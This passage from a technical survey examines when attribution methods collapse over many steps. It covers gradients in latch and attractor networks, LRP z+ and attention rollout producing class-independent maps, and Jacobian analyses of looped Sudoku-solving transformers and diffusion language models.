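| 100 | $10^{-76}$ | $-10^{-76}$ | −1.92 |

The first input permanently decides the output, but its attribution score after 100 steps is so small that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero. The gradient is still correct for small changes. Lowering the first input from 0.5 to 0.4, or even to 0.1, leaves the output after 100 steps at 0.958, and only a change of sign would alter it.

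The output is therefore almost a step function of the first input, flat on both sides and extremely steep at zero. If the first input is exactly zero, the state stays at zero and the derivative after 100 steps is $2^{99}$, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$. Pascanu and colleagues describe the general case, in which crossing the boundary between two basins of attraction (the sets of states that lead to different attractors) sends the network towards a different attractor. This can make a large difference later unless further inputs counteract it.

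In principle, integrated gradients handles the step. It averages the gradients along the line from 0 to 0.5 and gives the first input a score of 0.958, the full change in output. But almost all of that score comes from a tiny interval next to zero. A program that samples the midpoints of 50 equal intervals misses this tiny interval and returns a score of practically zero. If the program includes zero as one of 50 equally weighted points, the score is about $6 \times 10^{27}$. Checking whether the scores add up to the change in output would expose both errors.

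Increasing $w$ makes the latch more reliable but also makes its gradient vanish faster. Bengio and colleagues show that inputs below a critical size cannot flip a settled latch, however long they last, and that this critical size increases with $w$. For $w = 1.25$, the critical size is 0.078 and the derivative is multiplied by 0.62 at each step. For $w = 2$, the critical size is 0.53 and the multiplier is 0.17. For $w = 3$, they are 1.30 and 0.03.

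The latch can't shrink every difference between states, because its two stored values would then merge. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019), which measures how much information a network's state retains, makes the related point that a network may be unable to retain information indefinitely if its update shrinks all differences. With $w = 2$, the latch doubles small differences around zero, which separates the two stored values, and shrinks differences near the stable states, which preserves them. Once a trajectory has settled, however, it passes only through the region where differences shrink.

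Trained networks also store categories. Fan and colleagues cite research that found LSTM units that hold grammatical number (singular or plural) and others that control when the network stores and releases it. We can't tell from this finding alone whether the gradient vanishes, because an LSTM could hold the category by keeping a forget gate near 1, which preserves the gradient, or by settling into one of two stable states, which doesn't.

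### Keeping a memory and keeping a gradient

Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023), in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, treat these as separate properties of a network's dynamics. Their interest is in learning, but they study the derivative of a late state with respect to an early one, which attribution also uses. Their analysis covers infinitely long spans in networks that receive only weak input.

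| Dynamics | What lasts | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stable state | Nothing | Negative | Vanishes |
| Two stable states | One bit | Negative | Vanishes |
| Line attractor | A value on a continuous range | Zero | Persists |
| Stable oscillation | A shift in timing | Zero | Persists |

The first two rows have the same gradient behaviour but different memories, so a user cannot tell from a vanished gradient whether the network has forgotten an input. A lasting gradient doesn't guarantee a usable memory either. In the oscillation, as in the trained sine-wave network, only a shift in timing lasts, and the network can recover it only with a reference for where the cycle would otherwise have been. Park and colleagues suggest comparing the oscillation with a second oscillator of the same period.

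A $d$-dimensional continuous attractor has $d$ zero exponents, so a network that stored two independent totals on a plane could give two distinct gradient patterns over any span.

### A total that becomes a bit

An exact line attractor is fragile because almost any change in the weights moves its largest exponent away from zero. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, studied what remains after such a change. In their simplest example, two units inhibit each other:

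$$\dot a = -a + \max(0,\, 1 - b), \qquad \dot b = -b + \max(0,\, 1 - a) .$$

Every state with $a + b = 1$ and both values between 0 and 1 is a fixed point, so the network can store the difference $a - b$ indefinitely. A small change in the weights leaves either one stable fixed point or two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. But the state still moves slowly along the former line of fixed points, which Ságodi and colleagues call a ghost of the attractor.

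Strengthening both inhibitory connections by 1% turns the running total into a latch. The difference between the units then grows by about 1% per unit of time. If it starts at 0.1, it reaches only 0.11 after 10 time units, so the network still stores the original value with a slight error. After about 230 time units, one unit has silenced the other, and only the sign of the initial difference remains. The gradient of the final difference with respect to the initial one grows from 1 to about 10 as the state moves along the ghost line, then falls below one millionth by time 250.

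So the same network can store a running total over a short span and a single bit over a long one. The gradient is informative about the early input only over the short span. A fixed-point search that finds an approximate line of fixed points should therefore include an estimate of how far the state drifts over the span being studied.

Training can produce very slow drift. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) examines a recurrent network that has to remember a location for a later eye movement, with each unit's activity scaled by the activity of others. Most of the network's fixed points were neutral along the stored range, with a maximum drift speed of around $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$. The result was consistent across random starting weights and network sizes.

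### One network with both memories

A network can also use both a total and a latch. Suppose the total keeps 0.999 of its value at each step, and a separate latch has $w = 2$. Both receive an input of 0.5 at the first step and none afterwards, and the output is the total plus 5 times the latch's state.

After 100 steps, the gradient with respect to the first inputs of the total and the latch is about $(0.91,\ 5 \times 10^{-76})$. Any query that gives the total even a modest weight will produce nearly the same direction, so the gradient has collapsed onto the total. Changing the total's first input to $-0.5$ lowers the output by 0.91, exactly as the gradient predicts. The same change to the latch's first input flips the stored bit and lowers the output by 9.6, about ten times as much, but the gradient predicts almost no change.

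## Relevance rules that forget the class being explained

In the cases so far, any collapse came from the network's own Jacobians, and therefore from the function it computes. Some attribution methods replace the Jacobians with other matrices, whose product can collapse even when the Jacobian product does not. Deep image classifiers are a good test case because their layers correspond to time steps, the query is a class, and a theorem explains the collapse.

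### Sharing out a score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of one class, called its logit. It divides this score among the units of the layer below, then divides their shares among the units below them, and so on down to the pixels. The simplest rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. If $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ji}$ is its weight into unit $j$ above, then

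$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}h_i}{\sum_k w_{jk}h_k}\,R_j .$$

This signed rule is equivalent to gradient times input in networks built from linear layers, max pooling and ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. The z+ rule counts only the positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{[w_{ji}h_i]^+}{\sum_k [w_{jk}h_k]^+}\,R_j .$$

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, retrace how its inventors derived it. Take one active unit with output $R = w^\top h + b$, and move its input from $h$ in a direction $v$ until the output reaches zero. This happens at the point

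$$\tilde h = h - \frac{R}{w^\top v}\,v .$$

The unit is linear between $\tilde h$ and $h$, so its output equals $\sum_i w_i(h_i - \tilde h_i)$. Input $i$ receives the share $w_i v_i / (w^\top v)$. Setting $v = h$ gives the signed rule. Setting $v_i = h_i$ for inputs with positive weights and $v_i = 0$ for the rest gives the z+ rule. Sixt and Landgraf object that the theory hardly restricts the choice of $v$, so it can justify almost any explanation.

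Under both rules, each unit's shares add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) presents this as an advantage over gradients, which can shrink or explode with depth. But even when the total is preserved, the relevance for two different classes can end up with the same distribution over pixels.

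### The shrinking cone

The shares at layer $l$ form a matrix $Z_l$, with one column for each unit in the layer above. The relevance of the input is $Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n r$, where $r$ contains the logit of the chosen class and zeros elsewhere. Under the z+ rule, all these matrices are non-negative.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) proves a theorem about such products. Let $A_1, A_2, \dots$ be a convergent sequence of non-negative matrices of bounded size, without zero columns. If the limit has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns, then the product $A_1 A_2 \cdots A_n$ approaches a rank-one matrix $c\,\gamma^\top$, apart from its overall scale. When the matrices conserve relevance, every entry of $\gamma$ is 1, so each class gets the same pattern $c$ multiplied by its logit.

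The proof has a simple geometric interpretation. The columns of $A_1$ have no negative entries, so they span a cone within the positive quadrant (or its equivalent in more dimensions). Each column of $A_1A_2$ is a sum of these columns with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone. If two columns of $A_2$ are not orthogonal, they both give weight to at least one column of $A_1$ in common, which brings the corresponding columns of $A_1A_2$ closer together. The cone narrows with each layer until only one direction is left.

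Orthogonal columns have no such overlap, so the theorem excludes them. It also excludes the two-memory network, whose Jacobian is non-negative but diagonal. That network collapsed without any mixing, because its gains were unequal. Convolutional layers are an intermediate case, because each unit receives input only from a small neighbourhood. Relevance converges to a fixed pattern first within each image location, then more slowly across locations as the neighbourhoods overlap.

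### A collapse that the network does not have

A network with two units per layer shows how the z+ rule can collapse on its own. Each layer multiplies by the matrix $W$ below and applies a ReLU, and the input is $(2, 1)^\top$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The activations are the same at every layer, and the ReLUs change nothing. Since $W^2$ is the identity matrix, an even number of layers returns the input unchanged. The score of class 1 then equals the first input, and the score of class 2 equals the second. The two rules give the share matrices

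$$Z_{\text{signed}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 1.6 \\ 0.4 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 1 \\ 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The table shows how much of each class score the rules assign to the first input.

| Layers | Signed rule, class 1 | Signed rule, class 2 | z+ rule, class 1 | z+ rule, class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 76% | 60% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 72.2% | 69.6% |
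| 10 | 100% | 0% | 71.43% | 71.42% |

The signed rule is right at every depth. The z+ rule gives both classes practically the same explanation after ten layers. It assigns 29% of class 1's score to the second input, even though setting that input to zero leaves the score at exactly 2.

The difference comes from cancellation. The top right entry in the square of the signed matrix is $0.6 \times 1.6 - 1.6 \times 0.6 = 0$. The z+ rule deletes the negative share, so nothing cancels, and each extra layer shrinks the difference between the two explanations to 40% of its previous size.

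### Tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Sixt and colleagues tested attribution methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. VGG-16 has 16 layers of weights, while ResNet-50 has 50 and uses skip connections that add a block's input to its output.

One test compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The failing methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. On a VGG-16 example, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

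*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced another test, which replaces the network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer, and checks whether the map changes. The methods that failed still produced similar maps after the randomization reached the convolutional layers. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a z+ map, as expected if the class affects the map only through its logit.

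Sixt and colleagues also introduced a more direct measure, cosine similarity convergence. They replace the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, send both backward, and measure the angle between them at each earlier layer. This is much like comparing the gradients of several queries, but it works for any backward rule. In convolutional layers, they compare the vectors at each image location separately. A cosine of 1 in these layers means the pattern within each location is fixed, although later layers may still change how strongly each location counts.

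| Method | What it sends backward | Did the vectors align? |
|---|---|---|
| z+ rule (also used by Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop) | Positive shares only | Yes, among the fastest |
| LRP with α = 2, β = 1 | Positive shares times 2, minus negative shares | Yes |
| LRP with α = 5, β = 4 | Positive shares times 5, minus negative shares times 4 | Less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
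| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Signal directions estimated from data | Yes |
| Guided Backprop, Deconv, RectGrad | Gradients with negative or small values removed | Yes |
| Signed rule | Gradient times input | No |
| DeepLIFT | Positive and negative differences from a reference input | No |

All the methods marked "yes" reached a cosine of at least 0.99, but the theorem does not cover all of them. Guided Backprop and related methods apply a nonlinear step in the backward pass, so they do not amount to a fixed matrix product. LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 has negative entries but still collapsed, so negative entries prevent collapse only if they are large enough to cancel much of the positive ones.

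DeepLIFT keeps separate accounts of positive and negative relevance, but lets them mix. For units whose activation is above its reference value, the positive relevance is

$$r^+_l = (W^+)^\top r^+_{l+1} + (W^-)^\top r^-_{l+1},$$

where $W^+$ and $W^-$ contain the positive and negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed the second term, and its counterpart in the negative account, DeepLIFT collapsed too. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because they changed only the mixing.

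The gradient did not collapse in either network, so depth alone was not the cause. But these products are short compared with those of a recurrent network, and signed matrices can also align over enough steps if there is a Lyapunov gap. Cancellation makes it possible for them to avoid the collapse that must occur in a long product of overlapping non-negative matrices.

### Partial repairs and replies

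Gu, Yang and Tresp had already described the problem in 2018, in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. They blamed the ReLUs and pooling layers, which route relevance in the same way for every class. To fix it, they subtract a map for the other classes from the map for the chosen one. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation and point out that subtraction does not stop the convergence. Unlike the difference between two gradients, the difference between two z+ maps need not describe the difference between the two outputs.

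Composite methods use the signed rule, or a numerically more stable version of it, for the final dense layers and the z+ rule for the convolutional ones. *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* (2025) still uses this combination. In VGG-16, the combination makes the maps depend on the class again, but changing the class mostly rescales coarse regions of an otherwise fixed map. In ResNet-50, the late convolutional layers mix information from the whole image, and the relevance still converges globally.

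Arras, Osman and Samek, who develop relevance methods, replied in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020). They tested the methods on questions about images of simple objects, where the correct region is known. The z+ rule located the right objects well, and they suggested that the collapse might matter only in extremely deep networks. But Sixt and colleagues had found a median cosine above 0.999999 in a network of six layers.

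Sixt and Landgraf then trained the same type of network and compared 1,000 maps. The maps changed substantially when the question changed, but hardly at all when they were computed for a wrong answer to the same question. The network combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so the question affects the activations that the z+ rule uses. The maps can therefore highlight the right object without showing why the network chose one answer over another.

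Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticize the randomization test because random noise passes it easily. A skip connection can also carry most of the signal around a randomized layer, so the output barely changes and a faithful map should barely change either. They also tested maps by blurring the highest-scoring patches of an image, and found that several LRP variants and Guided Backprop identified influential regions better than the gradient did. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, add that the randomization test's result depends on the task, and that Guided Backprop passes a modified version of the test.

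These are good reasons not to rank methods by randomization scores, but they do not explain why a cat and a dog get the same map, since that comparison does not change the trained weights. The blurring results are also compatible with collapse, because ImageNet photographs usually show one main kind of object. A map that marks this object will do well for the predicted class even if it is identical for every other class.

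### Newer rules and attention rollout

The gamma rule, recently applied to transformers and Mamba, lies between the signed rule and the z+ rule. It multiplies positive contributions by $1+\gamma$ before computing the shares. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, note that it approaches the z+ rule as $\gamma$ grows. In the two-unit network, each layer preserves all of the difference between the classes when $\gamma = 0$, 83% when $\gamma = 0.25$, 63% when $\gamma = 1$ and 40% as $\gamma \to \infty$. After ten layers, 15% of the difference remains with $\gamma = 0.25$ and only 1% with $\gamma = 1$. So a small $\gamma$ may be safe in a shallow network but cause a collapse in a deep one.

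The same paper proves that scores under a related family of rules, which includes z+, have bounds that do not depend on the size of the weights. It gives this as the reason such maps react so little to randomization. Bounded scores are useful when averaging many maps, but the z+ rule, which has the tightest bounds in the family, still collapses.

Attention rollout creates a similar collapse in transformers. Each layer updates every token (here a word, image patch or table column) using a weighted average over all tokens, and the attention matrix $A$ contains the weights. Rollout replaces $A$ with $\tfrac12(I+A)$, where the identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection, and multiplies the results across layers. Each row of the product is supposed to show which inputs contribute to one output token. All the factors are non-negative, as in some graphs of influence between generated tokens.

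In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) trained transformers to predict age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements. They measured collapse with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between two rows and equals zero when all rows are the same. The coefficient fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.0000015 with 20, while accuracy hardly changed.

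Most of this decline probably comes from the method's factor of one half, which a real transformer does not apply to its skip connections. If attention were completely uniform, each layer would halve the differences between rows, giving 0.125 after 3 layers and 0.00000095 after 20, both close to the measured figures.

Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, found that the averaged rollout for DINOv2-L, a 24-layer image model, had a coefficient of 0.0022, so rollout gives every image patch nearly the same explanation. Yet the model still distinguishes the patches, since its patch features are good enough to label individual pixels. Rollout omits the matrices that transform each token's content, which can have negative entries, and the layers that process each token separately.

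Sometimes the user wants a single pattern. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) applies one attention matrix repeatedly until every starting point leads to the same vector, then uses that vector to rank tokens by overall importance. This is reasonable because the ranking is not meant to explain any particular output.

### Relevance through a long recurrence

The two-unit classifier uses the same matrix at every layer, so it can also serve as a recurrent network. Over 100 steps, the z+ rule shrinks the difference between two queries by a factor of about $10^{40}$, while their gradients remain perpendicular. Sixt and colleagues expect the z+ rule to converge in unrolled recurrent networks in general, but they did not measure how fast this happens in LSTMs or GRUs. They knew of only one earlier application to recurrent networks, and it used the signed rule.

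How the cone shrinks should depend on the architecture. In a diagonal recurrence, each channel passes relevance only to its own past, so the cone need not shrink from one time step to the next, though it can still shrink in the layers between recurrences.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, extend relevance to any set of units in any layer, including those of unrolled recurrent networks. They fix the total relevance at 1 so that scores can be compared across layers, and between early and late steps even when the gradient would vanish. This normalization does not ensure that different queries get different explanations.

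One can test whether a collapse comes from the method or the model by sending the same queries backward twice, once with the relevance rule and once with the ordinary gradient. If the relevance maps agree across queries but the gradients differ, the rule caused the collapse. If the gradients also agree, the collapse comes from the network itself.

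## Recursive puzzle solvers and looped transformers

A looped transformer is a recurrent model that receives its whole input at once and repeatedly applies the same few layers to a hidden state. *DeepLoop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines its effective depth as the number of stored blocks times the number of rounds, so 3 blocks applied 10 times give a depth of 30. Each round revises a draft answer instead of adding a word, but the derivative across many rounds still contains a product of Jacobians.

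Many of these models feed the original input back in at every step. This gives the input a shorter path to the output from each later step, while an early hidden state can affect the output only through the long product of Jacobians. Attribution to the input can therefore behave very differently from attribution to an early hidden state.

### Puzzles unfinished at step 16

Tiny Recursive Models are small looped networks that solve puzzles. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies two that solve Sudoku. One has 6.8 million parameters and shares information between cells through attention. The other has 5.0 million and shares it through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of dense layers. Each model carries a high-level and a low-level state, which together contain 99,328 numbers.

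The models normally stop after 16 steps. Krishna and colleagues ran them for 512 steps on 1,000 hard puzzles without changing the weights. The attention model's solve rate rose from 59.2% to 87.5%, and the MLP model's from 74.4% to 91.9%. The attention model solved 283 of the 408 puzzles it had missed at step 16, typically around step 62, and the MLP model solved 175 of the 256 it had missed. The puzzles the attention model never solved were, if anything, slightly easier by the dataset's rating.

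The hidden state changes much more before the model solves a puzzle than after. At step 16, the attention model's low-level state was still changing by 76% of its length per step on puzzles it would solve later, but by only 2.5% on puzzles it had already solved. The high-level state usually made its largest jump at the step where the model solved the puzzle, and then both states settled. The attention model solved 875 puzzles at some point and never lost the solution to 859 of them.

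The choice of step affects what a gradient explains. If the model solves a puzzle at step 62, a gradient taken at step 16 explains a provisional guess. It may be correct for that guess but reveal little about the final answer.

### Two gains at one state

Let $s_t$ be the joint hidden state, $J_t$ the Jacobian of one step, and $d_t$ the unit vector along the model's next move, from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. Krishna and colleagues compared the gain along the model's own motion with the largest gain in any direction:

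$$\gamma_t = |J_t d_t| , \qquad \sigma_1(J_t) = \max_{|v|=1} |J_t v| .$$

The first is roughly the length of the next move divided by the length of the current one. They measured both at 750 states of the attention model, taken from 150 puzzles at five steps each. The table gives the medians.

| Step | Puzzles | Gain along own motion | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Solved by step 16 | 0.83 | 25.7 |
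| 16 | Solved later | 2.28 | 392 |
| 16 | Never solved | 3.44 | 529 |
| 512 | Solved by step 16 | 0.25 | 26.8 |
| 512 | Solved later | 0.31 | 26.9 |
| 512 | Never solved | 2.09 | 317 |

By step 512, each update to the state on solved puzzles is about a quarter to a third as long as the one before. But at the same states, a small perturbation in the worst direction grows about 27-fold. The largest gain exceeded 1 at every state tested.

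The gain of a single step therefore varies greatly with direction, and the condition number is around 100 or more. But two gains aren't enough to determine how many directions are strongly amplified. The second singular value could be close to 27 or close to zero, and Krishna and colleagues did not report it.

The model's motion is almost perpendicular to the most amplified direction. The median squared cosine between them is 0.0000415, which corresponds to an angle of 89.6°. That is about four times the squared cosine expected for two random directions in a space with 99,328 dimensions, which is about 0.00001. Even this small overlap may matter, because multiplying the cosine, 0.0064, by a gain of 27 gives 0.17, a large part of the measured gain of 0.25 to 0.31. This estimate is rough because the median overlap includes unsolved puzzles.

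### What misaligned steps imply

If every step amplified the same direction 27-fold, 16 steps would amplify it by a factor of about $10^{23}$. That would require each step's most amplified output direction, $u_1(t)$, to line up with the next step's most sensitive input direction, $v_1(t+1)$. Krishna and colleagues found a median squared cosine of only 0.000049 between them. The overlap is small partly because the most sensitive input lies almost entirely in the high-level state, while the amplified output lies mostly in the low-level one.

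Two steps applied to $v_1(t)$ give

$$J_{t+1}J_t\,v_1(t) = \sigma_1(J_t)\sum_i \sigma_i(J_{t+1})\,\big(v_i(t+1)^\top u_1(t)\big)\,u_i(t+1) .$$

With a cosine of 0.007, the first term of the sum contributes a gain of $27 \times 0.007 \times 27 \approx 5$, instead of the 729 that perfect alignment would give. Each further step along this route multiplies the gain by about 0.19. Multiplying the largest one-step gains together therefore greatly overstates long-run growth.

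It does not follow that the whole product keeps many directions. Suppose each step erased everything except one direction, so that $J = 27\,u v^\top$ with $v^\top u = 0.007$. The product over $T$ steps would be

$$J^T = 27^T\, 0.007^{\,T-1}\, u v^\top .$$

Poor alignment shrinks the gradient with every step but adds no directions, so every query still receives the direction $v$. Misalignment can also prevent collapse, as when a quarter turn between two lopsided steps made their gains cancel exactly. The random tanh networks lie between these extremes. Their leading directions should overlap only by chance from one step to the next, yet the networks lose most of their directions within 100 steps.

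Krishna and colleagues did not decompose the product over several steps or compare gradients for different outputs, so their measurements are compatible with any of these outcomes. Sudoku would suit such a comparison well. One could compare the gradients of the scores for particular digits in two blank cells.

### Following a change for 16 steps

Krishna and colleagues moved the hidden state by a ten-thousandth of its length, continued running the model, and measured the distance between the new trajectory and the original. The first four rows of the table give the median size of the change at solved states, as a multiple of its original size. The last row gives the median squared overlap between one step's amplified output and the next step's most sensitive input, across solved and unsolved puzzles. The table includes a second attention model from a separate training run.

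| Measurement | Attention model | Second attention model | MLP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most amplified direction, after 1 step | 24.4 | 21.1 | 6.6 |
| Most amplified direction, after 16 steps | 0.10 | 0.096 | 1.91 |
| Own motion, after 1 step | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Own motion, after 16 steps | 0.012 | 0.0070 | 0.18 |
| Squared overlap between successive steps | 0.000049 | 0.00014 | 0.0018 |

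In both attention models, the change grows at first and then shrinks. The MLP result is less clear. The confidence interval around 1.91 runs from 0.87 to 2.74, and the change had shrunk below its starting size at 42% of the states. A longer run might show that it shrinks in the MLP model too.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that the MLP model's greater overlap between steps is consistent with this slower recovery. But this overlap is too small to sustain the change by itself. A gain of 6.5 times a cosine of 0.043 gives a factor of only about 0.28 per step along the leading route, so other directions probably carry most of the change that remains after 16 steps.

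Random changes don't show how many directions survive either. In the attention model, a random change to the low-level state shrank to about 1% of its size over 16 steps on solved puzzles. This would happen if the product shrank every direction to 1%, but also if it erased every direction except one and amplified that one about threefold, because a random vector in such a large space overlaps very little with any single direction.

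On unsolved puzzles, the same kind of change grew about 4,500-fold, to nearly half the length of the state. As in the chaotic networks, the linear approximation fails at that scale, so a gradient across 16 steps of an unsolved puzzle can predict only the effects of changes much smaller than a ten-thousandth of the state's length.

### Growth before decay

A change can grow at first and then die out even if every step applies the same matrix. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, illustrates this with

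$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^T = 0.9^T \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5T/0.9 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The operator norm of $J$, its largest singular value, is just over 5. Its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is 0.9. The norm limits growth over one step, while the spectral radius gives the long-run rate. A change along the second coordinate grows about 19-fold over the first ten steps and falls below its original size at step 55.

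The norm and the spectral radius are equal for normal matrices, which satisfy $JJ^\top = J^\top J$, so a gap between them means the matrix is non-normal. Krishna and colleagues mention non-normality as a possible explanation for the bursts of growth they report, but they did not test it. Leading directions that change from state to state could have a similar effect.

Non-normality can also cause collapse. Apart from the factor of $0.9^T$, this matrix behaves like the earlier example of an object moving at constant speed. Its two eigenvalues are equal, so there is no Lyapunov gap, but the ratio of the singular values of $J^T$ is about $31T^2$. After ten steps the ratio exceeds 3,000, and most queries have nearly the same gradient direction.

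Buehlmaier looked for non-normality in small looped transformers of the form

$$h_{t+1} = a\,h_t + f(h_t, e) ,$$

where $e$ is the input, $f$ is the transformer block's contribution, and the carry $a$ is the fraction of the old state that each step keeps. The networks had random weights, 32 channels and 16 tokens. In every network that settled to a fixed point, the operator norm exceeded 1 while the spectral radius stayed below it. The averages were 1.88 and 0.84 for a carry of 0.3, and 1.07 and 0.97 for a carry of 0.9. The pattern held at a carry of 0.9 in networks with up to 256 channels, but not in two networks that gave each channel its own carry, where the norm fell just below 1.

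Eigenvalues are a poor guide to attribution in these models. Buehlmaier proves that when each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the eigenvalues depend only on how each token affects itself. They don't reflect how one token influences another, which is often what a user wants explained.

Some directions are also irrelevant to every query. If the block uses layer normalization, adding the same number to all of a token's channels doesn't change the block's contribution. Only the carry acts on this shift, multiplying it by $a$ at each step, so each token has at least one eigenvalue equal to $a$. The readout's normalization then removes the shift, so no output depends on it. An effective rank computed for the whole state would still count such directions if they survived.

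### An answer that exists only briefly

The fixed point of Buehlmaier's trained model does not explain the model's correct answers. The model had to copy a symbol seven positions along a sequence, although each position could attend only to itself and the one before it. It was 100% accurate at its training length of 8 steps, 42% accurate at 10 steps, and near chance from 12 steps onward. Training had made the fixed point more stable, lowering its spectral radius from 0.84 to about 0.72, but the readout could no longer recover the answer there.

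At step 8, the spectral radius was 1.24 on one input and 1.66 on another. An explanation of the answer must use the Jacobians from the actual run. The same was true of the sentiment networks, where analysis at fixed points missed the effect of modifiers.

The task remained learnable with the carry fixed at 0.02. By itself, that carry would preserve only about $3 \times 10^{-14}$ of the state over 8 steps, so the symbol must have travelled mainly through the transformer block. Multiplying the carries would therefore badly underestimate the gradient, as multiplying update gates did in gated networks.

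### Rereading the puzzle

Feeding the input back in at every step limits how far attribution to that input can collapse. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, compares loops that receive their input only at the start with loops that receive it throughout, which have the form $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x)$. Let $A$ and $B$ be the derivatives of $F$ with respect to the state and the input at a fixed point. If the loop settles there and the spectral radius of $A$ is below 1, then

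$$\frac{dh_T}{dx} \to B + AB + A^2B + \dots = (I-A)^{-1}B .$$

The terms with high powers of $A$ come from early steps and vanish, but those from recent steps remain. If the input only sets the starting state, there are no recent terms, so the whole gradient vanishes. Labovich also shows that the fixed points of such a loop are almost always isolated, so the input can do little more than choose among preset end states, much as it chose a side in the one-unit latch.

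A loop with two independent modes shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the modes have eigenvalues 0.96 and 0.5, and the input feeds both equally. After 100 steps, the starting state's gain along the slow mode is about $2 \times 10^{28}$ times its gain along the fast one, so nearly every query yields the same attribution. For an input that enters at every step, the gains approach $1/(1-0.96) = 25$ and $1/(1-0.5) = 2$. Their ratio levels off at 12.5, so different queries can still yield clearly different attributions.

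The ratio could be much larger if an eigenvalue were closer to 1 or if $A$ were strongly non-normal. In Sudoku models that received the puzzle at every step, Labovich found average spectral radii of 0.89 to 0.97, but did not report operator norms. The limit applies only to the 40 of 80 runs that settled.

### Gradient cuts in the code

Krishna and colleagues could not obtain their Jacobians from the standard code, because it contains instructions that stop gradients partway through the computation. They removed these instructions and checked that the hidden states stayed exactly the same. Unlike gradient flossing, removing them does not change the model being explained.

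Such gradient cuts are common in this family of models. Li and colleagues point out that training for the related Hierarchical Reasoning Model sends gradients through only the last outer cycle. As with teacher forcing, gradient attribution then gives every state before the last cut a score of zero.

The puzzle's clues still get a score because they enter again after the cut, but that score leaves out their effect through earlier steps. If only the last step remained, both modes in the two-mode loop would have a gain of 1, instead of 25 for the slow mode and 2 for the other. The attribution would look less collapsed than the true gradient while missing 96% of the slow mode's effect.

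### Repetition in diffusion language models

A dominant Jacobian direction might still help find what drives a model's behaviour. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in models that turn random noise into text over many steps. At each step, the model predicts the vectors representing the finished text and feeds this prediction into the next step. This feedback, called self-conditioning, improves the text but also makes it repetitive. Strengthening the feedback increased repetition, and a model trained without it produced almost none.

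They looked for the responsible direction in two ways. The first used the Jacobian of the feedback, which describes how a small change in one prediction affects the next while the noisy text stays fixed. Applying this matrix repeatedly to a vector reveals the mode that lasts longest. This mode's gain was about equal to the second mode's 40% of the way through generation, but about three times as large at 80%, after repetition had levelled off.

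The second method used no derivatives. Zhang and colleagues generated 4,096 texts, averaged the feedback separately for the most and least repetitive quarters, and took the difference. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.45 to 0.56 with the leading Jacobian mode. Two random directions would have a cosine of about 0.04, so the two methods partly agree but do not find the same direction.

Subtracting the direction estimated from the texts at every step lowered the share of repeated four-word sequences from 7.28% to 4.48%, with almost no change in grammar scores. In a separate comparison at the same strength, subtracting a random direction raised repetition from 7.22% to 8.62%, and subtracting a direction estimated from shuffled repetition labels raised it to 7.82%. Subtracting the leading Jacobian mode reduced repetition less consistently across the strengths tested. Stronger subtraction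 of the estimated direction reduced repetition further, but made the texts as a group less like human writing.

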